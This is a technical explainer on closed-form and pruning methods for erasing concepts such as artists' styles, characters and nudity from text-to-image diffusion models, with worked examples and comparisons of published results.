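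This follows from UCE's update for one target, $\Delta W = (v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^T N^{-1}$. Multiplying the update by $p$ or $c$ gives the same vector, $v^* - W^{\text{old}}c$, scaled by $c^T N^{-1}p$ or $c^T N^{-1}c$ respectively. The ratio of the two shifts is therefore the ratio of these scalars.

In the example, $P$ contains the neighbour $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the two coordinate axes that UCE adds, so

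$$N = \begin{pmatrix}2.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad c^T N^{-1} \approx (0.45,\; -0.13)$$

This row's dot product is 0.165 with the neighbour and 0.451 with the target. The ratio is 0.37, the same as before.

Without the axes, the row $c^T N^{-1}$ becomes $(1, -0.75)$. Its dot product with the neighbour is zero, so the neighbour stays where it was, while the target moves all the way to the anchor. An exact solution like this exists whenever the target's embedding is not a linear combination of the preserved ones, and no other matrix can do better because the total error is zero. So a preserved concept moves either because the formula also penalises change in general, or because the preserve set is so large that its embeddings can be combined to give the target.

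UCE normally includes the general penalty, because the bracketed matrix may not be invertible without it. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that, with this penalty, the error on the preserve set always has a positive lower bound. The claim is slightly too strong, because the error is zero when the target embedding is orthogonal to every preserved embedding, but the embeddings of related words are rarely orthogonal.

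Reducing the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.01 cuts the neighbour's relative shift in the example from 0.37 to 0.01. But the penalty also limits changes to all the words that nobody listed, so those words can shift more with a weaker penalty.

### Double Projections

Zhang and colleagues replace the penalty on preserved concepts with a strict condition, $\Delta W P = 0$, so that no preserved output changes. Their method, Double Projections, first chooses a new output for the target and then finds the update.

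The first projection builds an anchor, which they call a proxy. The editor lists several safe concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix $S$, and the method computes

$$c^* = S\,(S^T S)^{+} S^T c$$

The superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when one safe embedding is a combination of others. The result is the mixture of safe concepts closest to the target. Using a closer proxy generally means the edit changes the matrix less. This step is optional, and the tests against UCE on Stable Diffusion skip it, giving both methods the same single anchor for each target.

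The second projection removes from the target's embedding everything that the preserved embeddings can express. The remainder, $c_\perp$, is the part of $c$ at right angles to all of them. For one target, the update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\;c_\perp^T}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

This is TIME's formula for a single token, with $c_\perp$ in place of $c$ and without $\lambda$. Every preserved embedding is orthogonal to $c_\perp$, so the edit doesn't change the output for any preserved embedding or any linear combination of them. The target's output becomes exactly $v^*$.

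In the example, $c_\perp = (0.64, -0.48)$ and the new matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.75\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

It maps the target to $(0, 1)$, the anchor's output, and the neighbour to $(0.6, 0.8)$, its original output.

### The cost to unlisted concepts

The exact solution requires a larger update to the matrix, equal in size to the target's displacement divided by the length of $c_\perp$. For embeddings of length one and a single preserved neighbour, that length is the sine of the angle between target and neighbour. In the example, the angle's cosine is 0.6, so its sine is 0.8 and the update is 1.25 times the target's displacement. At a cosine of 0.99, the update is about 7 times the displacement. The update can move an embedding of length one by up to its own size, so some words could move about seven times as far as the target.

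The table compares the null-space update with TIME and UCE, each with its weights set to 1. Every output shifts along the line from the target's old output to the anchor's. Each number is the shift as a fraction of the distance between those two outputs, and is negative when the shift is in the opposite direction.

| Embedding | TIME | UCE | Null-space update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
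| Preserved neighbour (0.6, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Unlisted, near the neighbour (0.5, 0.87) | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Unlisted, on the other side (0.6, −0.8) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.20 |

The unlisted word on the other side of the target now moves further than the target. Part of the increase comes from the stronger erasure, since UCE moves the target less than halfway. But the ratio of this word's shift to the target's also rises, from 0.83 under UCE to 1.20. An edit has little room to avoid other words in two dimensions, while in 768 dimensions most words will have only a small overlap with $c_\perp$. The same geometry applies, however, and the disturbance is greatest when the preserve set contains a near-synonym of the target.

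A long preserve set causes another problem. Each independent embedding rules out one more direction, and once the preserved embeddings can express the target, $c_\perp$ is zero and no update exists. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues therefore protect only the $k$ strongest directions in the preserve set, which they find by singular value decomposition (SVD), a method for ranking the directions in which a set of vectors extends. The exact guarantee then becomes a bound:

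$$\|\Delta W\,p\|_2 \;\le\; \|\Delta W\|_2\;\sigma_{k+1}$$

where $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the strength of the strongest unprotected direction. The bound weakens when the update is large, which happens when the target lies close to the protected directions.

### Results for Double Projections

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the ten object classes used for ESD and UCE, and five artists. They removed one concept at a time and measured how often a classifier still recognised it and how much its recognition of the other concepts fell. AGE, one of the methods compared, uses fine-tuning with adversarial training.

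| | ESD | AGE | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: recognition of the target | 7.2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Objects: drop for the other nine, in points | 19.5 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Artists: recognition of the target | 21.0% | 17.2% | 14.5% | 11.7% |
| Artists: drop for the other four, in points | 8.8 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

UCE's weaker removal of objects comes mostly from one class. After UCE was used to remove golf balls, the classifier still found them in 56% of images. UCE edited only the last token, so it redirected "ball" and left "golf" alone. Without golf balls, UCE's average detection rate would be 2.4%. For artists, the difference in preservation is 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues report no spread for either closed-form method because the edits are deterministic, but the generated images still vary with the starting noise.

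Preservation improved more clearly for objects, but it wasn't perfect. The other nine classes were in the preserve set, so according to the theorem their outputs should not change. But removing churches still lowered recognition of these classes by 6.1 points on average, compared with 15.1 for UCE.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the text encoder. The guarantee covers only the exact vectors in the preserve set. In a real prompt, the encoder adds information about each word's position and the other words around it, so "parachute" has a somewhat different embedding in every sentence. The part that differs can overlap with $c_\perp$. When they edited FLUX.1 at an embedding layer, before any mixing between words, the average drop was only 0.6 points, which fits this explanation. UCE's average drop also shrank, to 2.2 points.

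### SPEED

Li and colleagues use the same kind of constraint but start from much longer preserve sets: 1,734 artistic styles for erasing painters and 1,352 fictional characters for erasing cartoon figures. Embeddings have only 768 numbers, so lists this long can leave no direction free of preserved concepts. The usual fix, which they take from AlphaEdit, a null-space method for language models, is to treat directions where the preserved concepts have only small components as if they were free. Because those components are not zero, the edit changes the preserved concepts too.

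The starting point for SPEED is the loss

$$\|(W^{\text{old}} + \Delta\Pi)\,C - V^*\|_F^2 + \|\Delta\Pi\|_F^2$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the free directions and $\Delta\Pi$ is the actual change to the matrix. The second term, which Double Projections lacks, penalises large updates. For one target, the solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c)\;c_\perp^T}{1 + \|c_\perp\|^2}$$

This update cannot grow without bound. Instead, when a preserved neighbour is very close to the target, the target is erased less completely. In the two-number example, the neighbour stays in place and the target moves 39% of the way to the anchor. At a cosine of 0.99, the target would move only 2% of the way. This effect is weaker for longer embeddings, because the 1 in the denominator then matters less.

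Li and colleagues add three steps to this basic solution. The first, influence-based prior filtering, shrinks the preserve set. They compute an edit that ignores the set, measure how far it would move each concept in it, and keep only the concepts that would move more than average. For a single target, these are the concepts whose embeddings overlap most with the target's.

This filter can drop concepts that SPEED will disturb, because it measures the effect of a different edit from the one SPEED applies. In the example, a word with the embedding $(0, -1)$ has no overlap with the target, so the filter would drop it, but the null-space update moves it 0.75 times as far as the target. In Li and colleagues' tests, a lower threshold left too few free directions, and a higher one left too many concepts unprotected. In both cases, other painters' images changed more.

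Directed prior augmentation then adds variations of the remaining concepts. Adding random noise to an embedding often produces a meaningless vector, and protecting such vectors wastes free directions. SPEED therefore adds noise only along the direction that least affects the output of the matrix $W^{\text{old}}$, so each variation has nearly the same output as the original. It makes ten variations per concept and filters them in the same way.

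Lastly, SPEED uses invariant equality constraints to keep the outputs exactly unchanged for two inputs that are the same for every image. One is the marker that the encoder places at the start of each prompt, whose embedding never changes because later tokens can't affect it. The other is the empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance uses at every denoising step. SPEED protects the rest of the preserve set only approximately. Concepts that the filter drops have no protection beyond the size penalty, and the method treats any direction with a singular value below 0.1 as free to edit (below 0.0001 when it erases many concepts at once).

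### Results for SPEED

Li and colleagues tested what each step contributes by erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generating pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio. They computed the FID between images generated before and after the edit, where zero would mean no change.

| Method | Average FID for the other four painters |
|---|---|
| UCE | 44.5 |
| Null-space constraint alone | 50.4 |
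| With equality constraints | 48.2 |
| With equality constraints and filtering | 38.0 |
| Full SPEED | 29.4 |

The null-space constraint alone did worse than UCE's penalty. With a long preserve set, the constraint is only approximate and loses its advantage. Most of SPEED's improvement comes from choosing what to protect. Part of its lead over UCE also comes from editing only the value matrices. When Li and colleagues edited the keys as well, the average FID rose from 29.4 to 42.0, close to UCE's level, with almost no change in how well the edit removed Van Gogh.

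Li and colleagues also erased Picasso and Monet in separate edits. SPEED changed the benign painter's images less than UCE did in 10 of the 12 combinations of an erased and a benign painter. The two exceptions were Monet's images after Picasso was erased and Picasso's after Monet was erased. For cartoon characters, SPEED's advantage grew with the number of targets. After Snoopy's removal, the FID for Pikachu was 16.8 with SPEED and 19.1 with UCE. After the removal of Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob together, it was 21.4 with SPEED and 29.2 with UCE.

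### A different threshold for each layer

In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the null-space projection but vary the threshold for free directions across the U-Net's layers. They argue that changes to early layers do more damage because more layers follow and can amplify them. Early layers therefore get a threshold of 0.05 times the largest eigenvalue, and most later layers get 0.2 times. Because 0.2 is far from zero, the edit can use directions that preserved concepts also use.

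Their tests on nudity and violence show how much depends on this choice. They counted the exposed body parts a detector found in images generated from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, and measured image quality on COCO captions.

| Threshold | Exposed body parts | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 560 | 32.6 |
| Low in all layers | 178 | 31.3 |
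| High in all layers | 54 | 40.3 |
| Varied by layer (HOSE) | 116 | 34.9 |

Varying the threshold gives a result between the two extremes. Wei and colleagues also report a better FID for HOSE than for UCE (38.60) and SPEED (37.82), but this comparison is unreliable. Those two figures are identical to ones that Li and colleagues published for their own nudity test, which used the unedited model as the reference. HOSE's FID evidently uses another reference, since the unedited model scores 32.6 against it.

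HOSE also affected unrelated objects. Erasing the tench, a fish, lowered detection of churches and cassette players by 11 percentage points each. Judging by the percentages, there were about 36 images per class, so each drop is roughly four images.

### Orthogonal Concept Erasure

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to adding any update to the matrix. They treat each column of a key or value matrix as a neuron with a length and a direction. Adding $\Delta W$ changes the columns' lengths, their directions and the angles between them all at once. They propose instead multiplying the matrix by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects all the columns together and so preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

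They motivate this with a small experiment on the prompt concept "cat", in which they changed the key and value matrices in three ways:

| Change | What it alters | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all weights by 0.5 | Lengths only | Almost none |
| Rotate all columns together by a small amount | Directions, but not the angles between columns | The cat turns into something else |
| Rotate each column separately | Directions and the angles between columns | Overall image quality drops sharply |

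Sun and colleagues conclude that direction carries a concept's meaning and that the angles between columns sustain general image quality. Their evidence is a handful of pictures of one concept, with no measurements. The cat disappeared under the shared rotation, even though that rotation kept every length and angle and nobody had chosen it to target cats. Keeping the geometry is therefore not enough to protect benign concepts, and the method still needs a preserve set to find a rotation that spares them.

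To find the rotation, Sun and colleagues begin with UCE's loss and require the change to be orthogonal:

$$\min_{Q^TQ = I}\; \|QW^{\text{old}}C - V^*\|_F^2 + \|QW^{\text{old}}P - W^{\text{old}}P\|_F^2$$

This is a Procrustes problem, the task of rotating one set of points to match another as closely as possible. Put the current outputs side by side in a matrix $A = [W^{\text{old}}C,\; W^{\text{old}}P]$ and the desired outputs in $B = [V^*,\; W^{\text{old}}P]$. A rotation does not change the total length of the columns of $A$, so the only part of the loss that depends on $Q$ is $-2\,\text{tr}(Q^T B A^T)$. If the SVD of $BA^T$ is $U\Sigma Y^T$, the best choice is

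$$Q = UY^T$$

As with UCE, solving the objective exactly does not preserve the kept concepts exactly. An orthogonal matrix keeps the angle between any two outputs. In the two-number example, the target's output is 53 degrees from the neighbour's, and the anchor's output is 37 degrees from the neighbour's. No orthogonal matrix can move the target's output onto the anchor's and keep the neighbour's in place, because the angle between the target's and neighbour's outputs would have to shrink by 16 degrees. With equal weights and no other terms, the best solution splits the error, and both outputs miss their goals by 8 degrees. However, an orthogonal matrix never changes an output's length, so it cannot produce the sevenfold shifts that are possible with the null-space update.

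For many targets, Sun and colleagues found that matching each one to its anchor creates conflicts, so they compare subspaces instead. Let $R$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the targets' outputs and $R_*$ the projection onto the space spanned by the anchors' outputs. They replace $BA^T$ in the solution with

$$-\lambda_e\,(I - R_*)\,R \;+\; W^{\text{old}}\big(\lambda_0 K_0 + \lambda_r P P^T\big)\,W^{\text{old}\,T}$$

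The first term penalises any part of the targets' old directions that lies outside the anchors' space and survives the rotation. It is lowest when the rotation reverses those directions, so it pushes a target away from its old output without tying it to the anchor's output. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the images may end up between concepts. In the second term, $PP^T$ protects the named concepts and $K_0$ protects language in general. Sun and colleagues compute $K_0$ by averaging $cc^T$ over the tokens of 30,000 COCO captions, much as MEMIT summarises a language model's old keys.

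They apply the rotation only to the key matrices, while SPEED edits only the values. Li and colleagues had found that a null-space edit to the keys alone barely removed Van Gogh. Reversing a key may work better because it lowers the word's attention score wherever the score was high, so the word has less influence on the image.

Setting the three weights still involves a trade-off between erasure and preservation. When Sun and colleagues removed 100 celebrities and raised $\lambda_e$ from 900 to 1,200, recognition of the erased celebrities fell from 3.4% to 2.0%, but recognition of the preserved ones also fell, from 94.4% to 89.7%.

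### Results for Orthogonal Concept Erasure

Sun and colleagues removed each of ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used CLIP to classify images of the removed class and of the other nine. The averages over all ten edits are:

| | Recognition of the target | Recognition of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| ESD | 18.2% | 86.8% |
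| UCE | 13.5% | 98.4% |
| SPEED | 12.8% | 98.4% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 2.7% | 98.6% |

All three closed-form methods are within 0.3 points of the unedited model on the other nine classes. The test is too easy to rank them on preservation, since an image of a horse can change a lot and still look more like a horse than a ship. The test does separate them on removal, where SPEED left 58% of airplane images and 38% of bird images recognisable. SPEED's size penalty could cause this kind of failure, but the test doesn't isolate the reason.

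On COCO captions, Orthogonal Concept Erasure had a lower FID than UCE and SPEED after removing Van Gogh or Monet, but a higher FID after removing Picasso. COCO is a favourable test for this method because $K_0$ comes from the same collection of captions. When 100 celebrities were removed, leaving out $K_0$ raised the FID from 18.3 to 22.8.

Li and colleagues ran that celebrity test with the same design as Sun and colleagues: 100 celebrities to erase, 100 to preserve, five prompt templates and the same face recogniser. The two groups got very different results for UCE.

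| Tested by | Method | Recognition of erased celebrities | Recognition of preserved celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Unedited model | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| | UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| | SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| | UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| | SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| | Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 3.4% | 94.4% |

UCE erased every target but ruined most of the preserved faces in Li and colleagues' test, whereas in Sun and colleagues' test it left more than half of the targets recognisable and kept most of the preserved faces. Both teams state that they ran UCE's official code with its default settings, so its result at this scale must depend on some detail that neither reports. SPEED lost about four to five points on the preserved celebrities in both tests, which makes its advantage over UCE more credible than the size of that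 advantage in either test. Both teams checked preservation only on celebrities in the preserve set, so the tests measure how well each method protects listed people, not how it affects anyone else.

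## Does an edit built from a concept's name reach the concept in other wordings?

Kim and Qi's general formula for closed-form editing represents the concept to erase only as the embedding of a phrase. But a user can ask for a cat by writing "feline", or describe a cartoon character without naming it. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) argues that the gap between text and images limits any method that defines a concept by text alone. The paper points out that even words unrelated to nudity can evoke it.

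An edit affects a synonym only through the overlap between the synonym's embedding and the target's, which is also how it damages benign neighbours. A synonym with little overlap therefore barely changes. A null-space edit may change it even less, because it uses only the part of the target's embedding that lies outside the span of the preserve set.

### RECE repeats the edit

An edited matrix can often still produce the target's old output from a different input. In the two-number example, TIME's matrix maps the vector $(2, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$, which was the target's output before the edit. The null-space update moves the target all the way to the anchor, but its matrix still maps $(-0.33, 1.33)$ to $(1, 0)$.

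RECE (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*) looks for such inputs and erases them too. It first applies UCE, then solves a least-squares problem to find the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model are closest to those the target's name produced in the original model. It then applies UCE's formula again, with this embedding as the new target and the same anchor.

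Erasing these embeddings directly seriously damaged unrelated images. Gong and colleagues therefore penalise the length of the embedding when solving for it. A shorter embedding leads to a smaller edit, and a zero vector would change nothing. They use three rounds for nudity. After that, the newly computed embedding no longer produced nude images, and erasing it would only have harmed the model.

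On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. For everyday captions, the FID between the edited and original models' images was 1.82 with UCE and 2.82 with RECE. Gong and colleagues also tried prompts that a search tool had optimised against each edited model, and these still produced nudity 80% of the time with UCE and 65% with RECE.

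RECE also searches only for what the concept's name produced before the edit, which may be narrower than the concept. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model with "nudity" alone, the detector found 89 exposed female body parts and one male body part in 60 images. On the I2P prompts, RECE reduced exposed female body parts by 96% and male ones by 82%. UCE reduced them by 82% and 52%, respectively.

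### CURE removes a subspace of text embeddings

Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, remove a set of directions from the embedding space instead of redirecting individual vectors. The editor supplies phrases for the concept to forget and, optionally, for concepts to retain. CURE collects the token embeddings of each group in a matrix and uses SVD to find its directions $u_i$ and their strengths $\sigma_i$. Each direction gets a weight:

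$$f(r_i) = \frac{\alpha\, r_i}{(\alpha - 1)\,r_i + 1}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the direction's share of the group's total energy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The weighted directions form a matrix $P_f = \sum_i f(r_i)\,u_i u_i^T$ for the forget group and a similar matrix $P_r$ for the retain group. The edit is then

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\,\big(I - P_f + P_f P_r\big)$$

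Subtracting $P_f$ removes the target's directions, and adding $P_f P_r$ restores what they share with the retained concepts. The edit uses no anchor, so the rest of the prompt determines what the model draws.

Some evidence suggests that a concept occupies such a subspace. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that projecting prompt embeddings away from principal components of Van Gogh's style removed the style and left the main object in the picture.

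CURE's weights are below one unless a single direction holds all the energy. With $\alpha = 2$, which Das Biswas and colleagues use for most concepts, a direction with 60% of the energy gets a weight of 0.75, and one with 10% gets 0.18. The edit therefore removes only part of the target. It also only partly protects retained concepts, because $P_r$ has the same kind of weights.

Longer lists make this worse, since more directions share the same total. If ten directions had equal energy, the edit would remove only 18% of the component along each. This may explain a result from Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. After they erased one artistic style with CURE, the CLIP score was 21.2 for prompts with that style and 25.7 for prompts with other styles. After they erased ten styles together, the scores were 25.6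 and 25.8, so the edit had almost no effect on its targets.

Das Biswas and colleagues report strong removal of single concepts with CURE. After they erased Van Gogh's style, OpenAI's GPT-4o still recognised it in 30% of CURE's images, compared with 80% for RECE and 95% for UCE. They give much less evidence on other wordings. In sample images, a model edited with CURE to remove "cat" also stopped drawing cats for "feline", while models edited with other methods still drew them.

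Das Biswas and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk, a tool that searches for optimised prompts, brought back nudity in 28% of attempts against CURE, but Moon and colleagues got 98% with the same tool. The base models differed slightly (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5), and the two teams may have built the edit from different phrases.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) presents PARSE, a method for choosing the phrases. PARSE puts each token of the text encoder's vocabulary into a template such as "a photo of" and measures how the token changes the model's noise prediction. It selects the tokens whose effect is most similar to the target's, then drops any whose images don't consistently show the target. For the target "apple", this second check removes "fruit". PARSE thus finds related words by their effect on the model's output, but its initial candidates are still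 vocabulary tokens.

### CASE, step by step

Moon and colleagues' method, Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), builds the edit from the model's activity while it generates images. They first circulated it in May 2026 under the name PURE. A prompt fixes the keys and values, but the output of cross-attention also depends on the partly generated image. Two prompts with quite different embeddings may therefore lead to similar outputs if the model draws the same thing for both.

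1. The editor writes short prompts for the target. For Pikachu, these are the name itself and five phrases such as "a photo of Pikachu". The same six templates with nine other characters give 54 retain prompts.
2. The model generates images from every prompt, with ten random starting latents and ten denoising steps. At each step, CASE records the output $h$ of each of the 16 cross-attention layers and averages it over all image positions. Each layer then has 600 vectors for the target and 5,400 for the retained concepts.
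3. At each layer, SVD finds the main directions of each group. CASE keeps enough of them to account for 95% of the variance. With these directions as the columns of $V_F$ and $V_R$, the matrices $P_F = V_F V_F^T$ and $P_R = V_R V_R^T$ project onto the forget subspace and the retain subspace.
4. CASE combines them into one operator per layer, $E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$.
5. It multiplies both weight matrices by this operator: $W_K \leftarrow E\,W_K$ and $W_V \leftarrow E\,W_V$.

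The operator has the same form as CURE's, but it gives every selected direction full weight. It also multiplies the old matrix from the left, because it acts on the matrix's output instead of on the text embedding. Generation with the new weights takes no extra computation.

### Why the retain subspace stays fixed

If a vector $x$ lies in the retain subspace, projecting it onto that subspace changes nothing, so $P_R x = x$. Then

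$$E x = x - P_F(x - P_R x) = x - P_F\,0 = x$$

This holds even if $x$ also lies in the forget subspace, so the retained concepts take priority wherever the two overlap.

Among all matrices that leave the retain subspace fixed, $E$ is the closest to plain removal, $I - P_F$. To see this, split any candidate $M$ into $MP_R$ and $M(I - P_R)$. The constraint sets the first part to $P_R$. The second part is free, so the best choice is to copy plain removal there:

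$$E = P_R + (I - P_F)(I - P_R) = I - P_F(I - P_R)$$

The cost is weaker erasure. For a vector $x$ in the forget subspace, $P_F x = x$, and the formula reduces to $Ex = P_F P_R x$. Suppose the forget direction is $(1, 0)$ and the retain direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$E = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The retained vector stays at $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the target shrinks to $(0.36, 0)$. In general, the remaining share is the square of the cosine between the two directions.

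### Where the guarantee is only approximate

The algebra concerns attention outputs, but CASE edits the matrices that produce keys and values. For the values, the step from one to the other is nearly sound. The output at an image position is $h = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ are the tokens' values. If the attention weights $a_j$ stay the same, editing the values gives

$$\sum_j a_j\,E v_j = E \sum_j a_j v_j = E h$$

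Stable Diffusion 1.5 divides each of these layers into eight heads, each with its own attention weights. The operator mixes coordinates from different heads, so the equation is exact only when the heads weight the tokens the same way.

Applying $E$ to the key matrix is less justified. Keys have a different role from values and come from a separate matrix, so a direction that represents Pikachu in the attention output has no known meaning among the keys. The keys of a retained concept also need not lie in the retain subspace, so the edit can change them and shift the attention weights that the equation above assumes are fixed. Moon and colleagues never edit the keys and values separately. In Li and colleagues' tests of SPEED, leaving the keys unedited gave better results.

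Averaging over image positions also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a retained concept produces the outputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ at two positions. Their average is $(1, 0)$, so the retain subspace contains only the first axis. If the forget subspace is the second axis, the edit maps both outputs to $(1, 0)$, which preserves their average but removes the difference between the two positions. Averaging can also mix a small object's outputs with those of its background, so that the forget subspace includes part of the background.

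The 95% threshold leaves some of the retained concepts' variation unprotected, and the guarantee covers only concepts in the retain set. For nudity, Moon and colleagues used no retain set, so the operator was $I - P_F$.

### The probing test

Before testing any edits, Moon and colleagues compared how well text embeddings and activations identify a concept. They built a basis for each from the same six prompts, using SVD and the 95% threshold. In each basis, they trained a linear classifier to separate the target's prompts from those of the nine retained concepts. They then tested each classifier on new, more varied prompts for the target from the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024). Recall is the share of these prompts that the classifier assigned to the target.

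| Basis | Vectors in the basis | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 6 | 10.7% | 16.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Activations | 6 | 58.0% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| Activations | 600 | 58.8% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 65.8% |

Recall was about five times higher with activations. Six activation vectors worked almost as well as 600, so the larger number of vectors doesn't explain the difference.

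The test measures recall but not false positives. A classifier that assigned every prompt to the target would score 100%, so part of the gap could arise because the higher-scoring classifier assigns more prompts to the target, whether or not they belong there. The text basis also represents each prompt as a single vector, whereas cross-attention uses a separate vector for each token. A text-based edit could therefore still act on the token "Pikachu" in a long sentence that the classifier misses.

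It is also unclear how many of the new prompts omit the concept's name. According to the project page for the earlier version, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), text-based edits miss prompts that evoke a concept without naming it. But the page's sample prompts for the target include "Pikachu sitting on a pile of hay in a rustic barn". The probe may therefore mostly test whether a basis detects a familiar name in a longer sentence.

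### Text-based and activation-based edits compared

Moon and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing edited models. When they built CASE's subspaces from text embeddings instead of activations and kept the rest of the method the same, the target appeared in 39.2% of images, up from 13.9%. Retention was almost the same, at 61.3% with text embeddings and 60.6% with activations. CASE also had the best combined score of the eight methods they tested in all four concept categories.

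The activations must cover enough of the generation process. With one denoising step instead of ten, the target appeared in 74.1% of images, about as often as in the unedited model. With a single starting latent per prompt, the target appeared in only 8.8% of images, but retention fell to 53.1%. Moon and colleagues suggest that averaging over several latents keeps the edit from removing features specific to a single image.

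Better prompts can partly make up for the weakness of text-based edits. For Pikachu, Moon and colleagues replaced the six templates with between 6 and 50 natural sentences. Text-based edits then removed more of the target, but retention fell as the number of sentences grew. Activation-based edits removed the target well with only a few sentences, and retention improved with more.

They also varied the size of the retain set from 0 to 180 prompts. With no prompts, both kinds of edit removed Pikachu almost completely but badly damaged the other characters. As the set grew, Pikachu returned quickly under the text-based edit and more slowly under the activation-based one. Some return is expected algebraically, because a larger retain subspace can overlap more with the target. Retention improved little beyond the default of 54 prompts.

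## How does pruning find and delete the weights behind a concept?

CASE uses a model's activations to decide how to edit cross-attention. Pruning also uses activations, but usually those in the feed-forward layer. ConceptPrune (Chavhan et al.) runs the model on prompts with and without the target concept, scores every weight on both sets, and deletes the weights that matter most for the target.

### The Wanda score

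The second matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W_2$, turns a list of features $h$ into the layer's output. The entry $W_{ij}$ connects feature $j$ to output $i$ and contributes $W_{ij}h_j$ to it. A large weight therefore has little effect if its feature is rarely active, and a small weight can have a large effect if its feature is very active. Wanda, a rule that other researchers devised for shrinking language models, multiplies the two sizes:

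$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\;\|h_j\|_2$$

The activation norm $\|h_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations of feature $j$ over all prompts and image positions. The score ignores signs, so it measures how much a weight can change the output but not whether the weight pushes the image toward the target or away from it.

ConceptPrune deletes top-scoring weights, whereas a developer shrinking a language model deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row because the model can do without them.

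### Two conditions for a skilled weight

A weight with a high score on pictures in Van Gogh's style may be important for all pictures. Chavhan and colleagues therefore write prompts in pairs. For a style, they write a pair for each of 20 everyday nouns, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". For nudity, they pair "a photo of a naked man" with "a photo of a man", and do the same with other words for people. For most objects, they pair the object in a scene, such as "a parachute in a garden", with the scene alone, "a garden".

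The original model generates an image from every prompt in 50 denoising steps, using the same starting noise for the target and reference prompts. At each step, every weight gets one score from the target prompts and another from the reference prompts. Chavhan and colleagues call a weight skilled at that step if it meets two conditions:

1. Its target score is in the top $k$% of its row.
2. Its target score is higher than its reference score.

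Take a row with four weights, and let the first condition keep the top half.

| Weight | Target norm | Target score | Reference norm | Reference score | In the top half? | Skilled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.4 | Yes | No |

The first and fourth weights rank highest for the target. The fourth matters even more for ordinary pictures, so ConceptPrune keeps it and deletes only the first.

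The deletion also affects ordinary pictures. Suppose the activations at one image position equal the norms in the table. The row's output then falls from 3.6 to 1.6 for the target and from 2.9 to 2.4 for the reference. The drop is four times as large for the target, but the reference is affected because the first feature is active for the reference too.

The second condition gives the same result for every nonzero weight attached to a feature. Both scores contain the same $|W_{ij}|$, so the comparison reduces to whether the feature's norm is larger with the target than without it. The condition also sets no margin, so a feature that is 1% more active with the target passes, as does one that is four times as active. ConceptPrune can therefore delete weights that are useful for many pictures if the target slightly raises the activity of their features.

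### From ten masks to one matrix

The important features change as the picture takes shape, so each denoising step gives a different set of skilled weights. ConceptPrune usually takes the first ten steps and deletes every weight that is skilled in at least one of them:

$$\hat W_2 = W_2 \odot \neg\,(M_1 \lor M_2 \lor \dots \lor M_{10})$$

Here $M_t$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight that is skilled at step $t$ and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", $\neg$ swaps ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

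Suppose that at another step the target norms in the example are 1, 3, 5 and 2, and the reference norms stay the same. The target scores become 0.5, 3.0, 1.0 and 1.6. The second and fourth weights are in the top half, but only the second exceeds its reference score. Combining the two steps deletes the first and second weights. The pruned matrix replaces the original for all 50 steps, so both weights are missing even at steps where they were not skilled.

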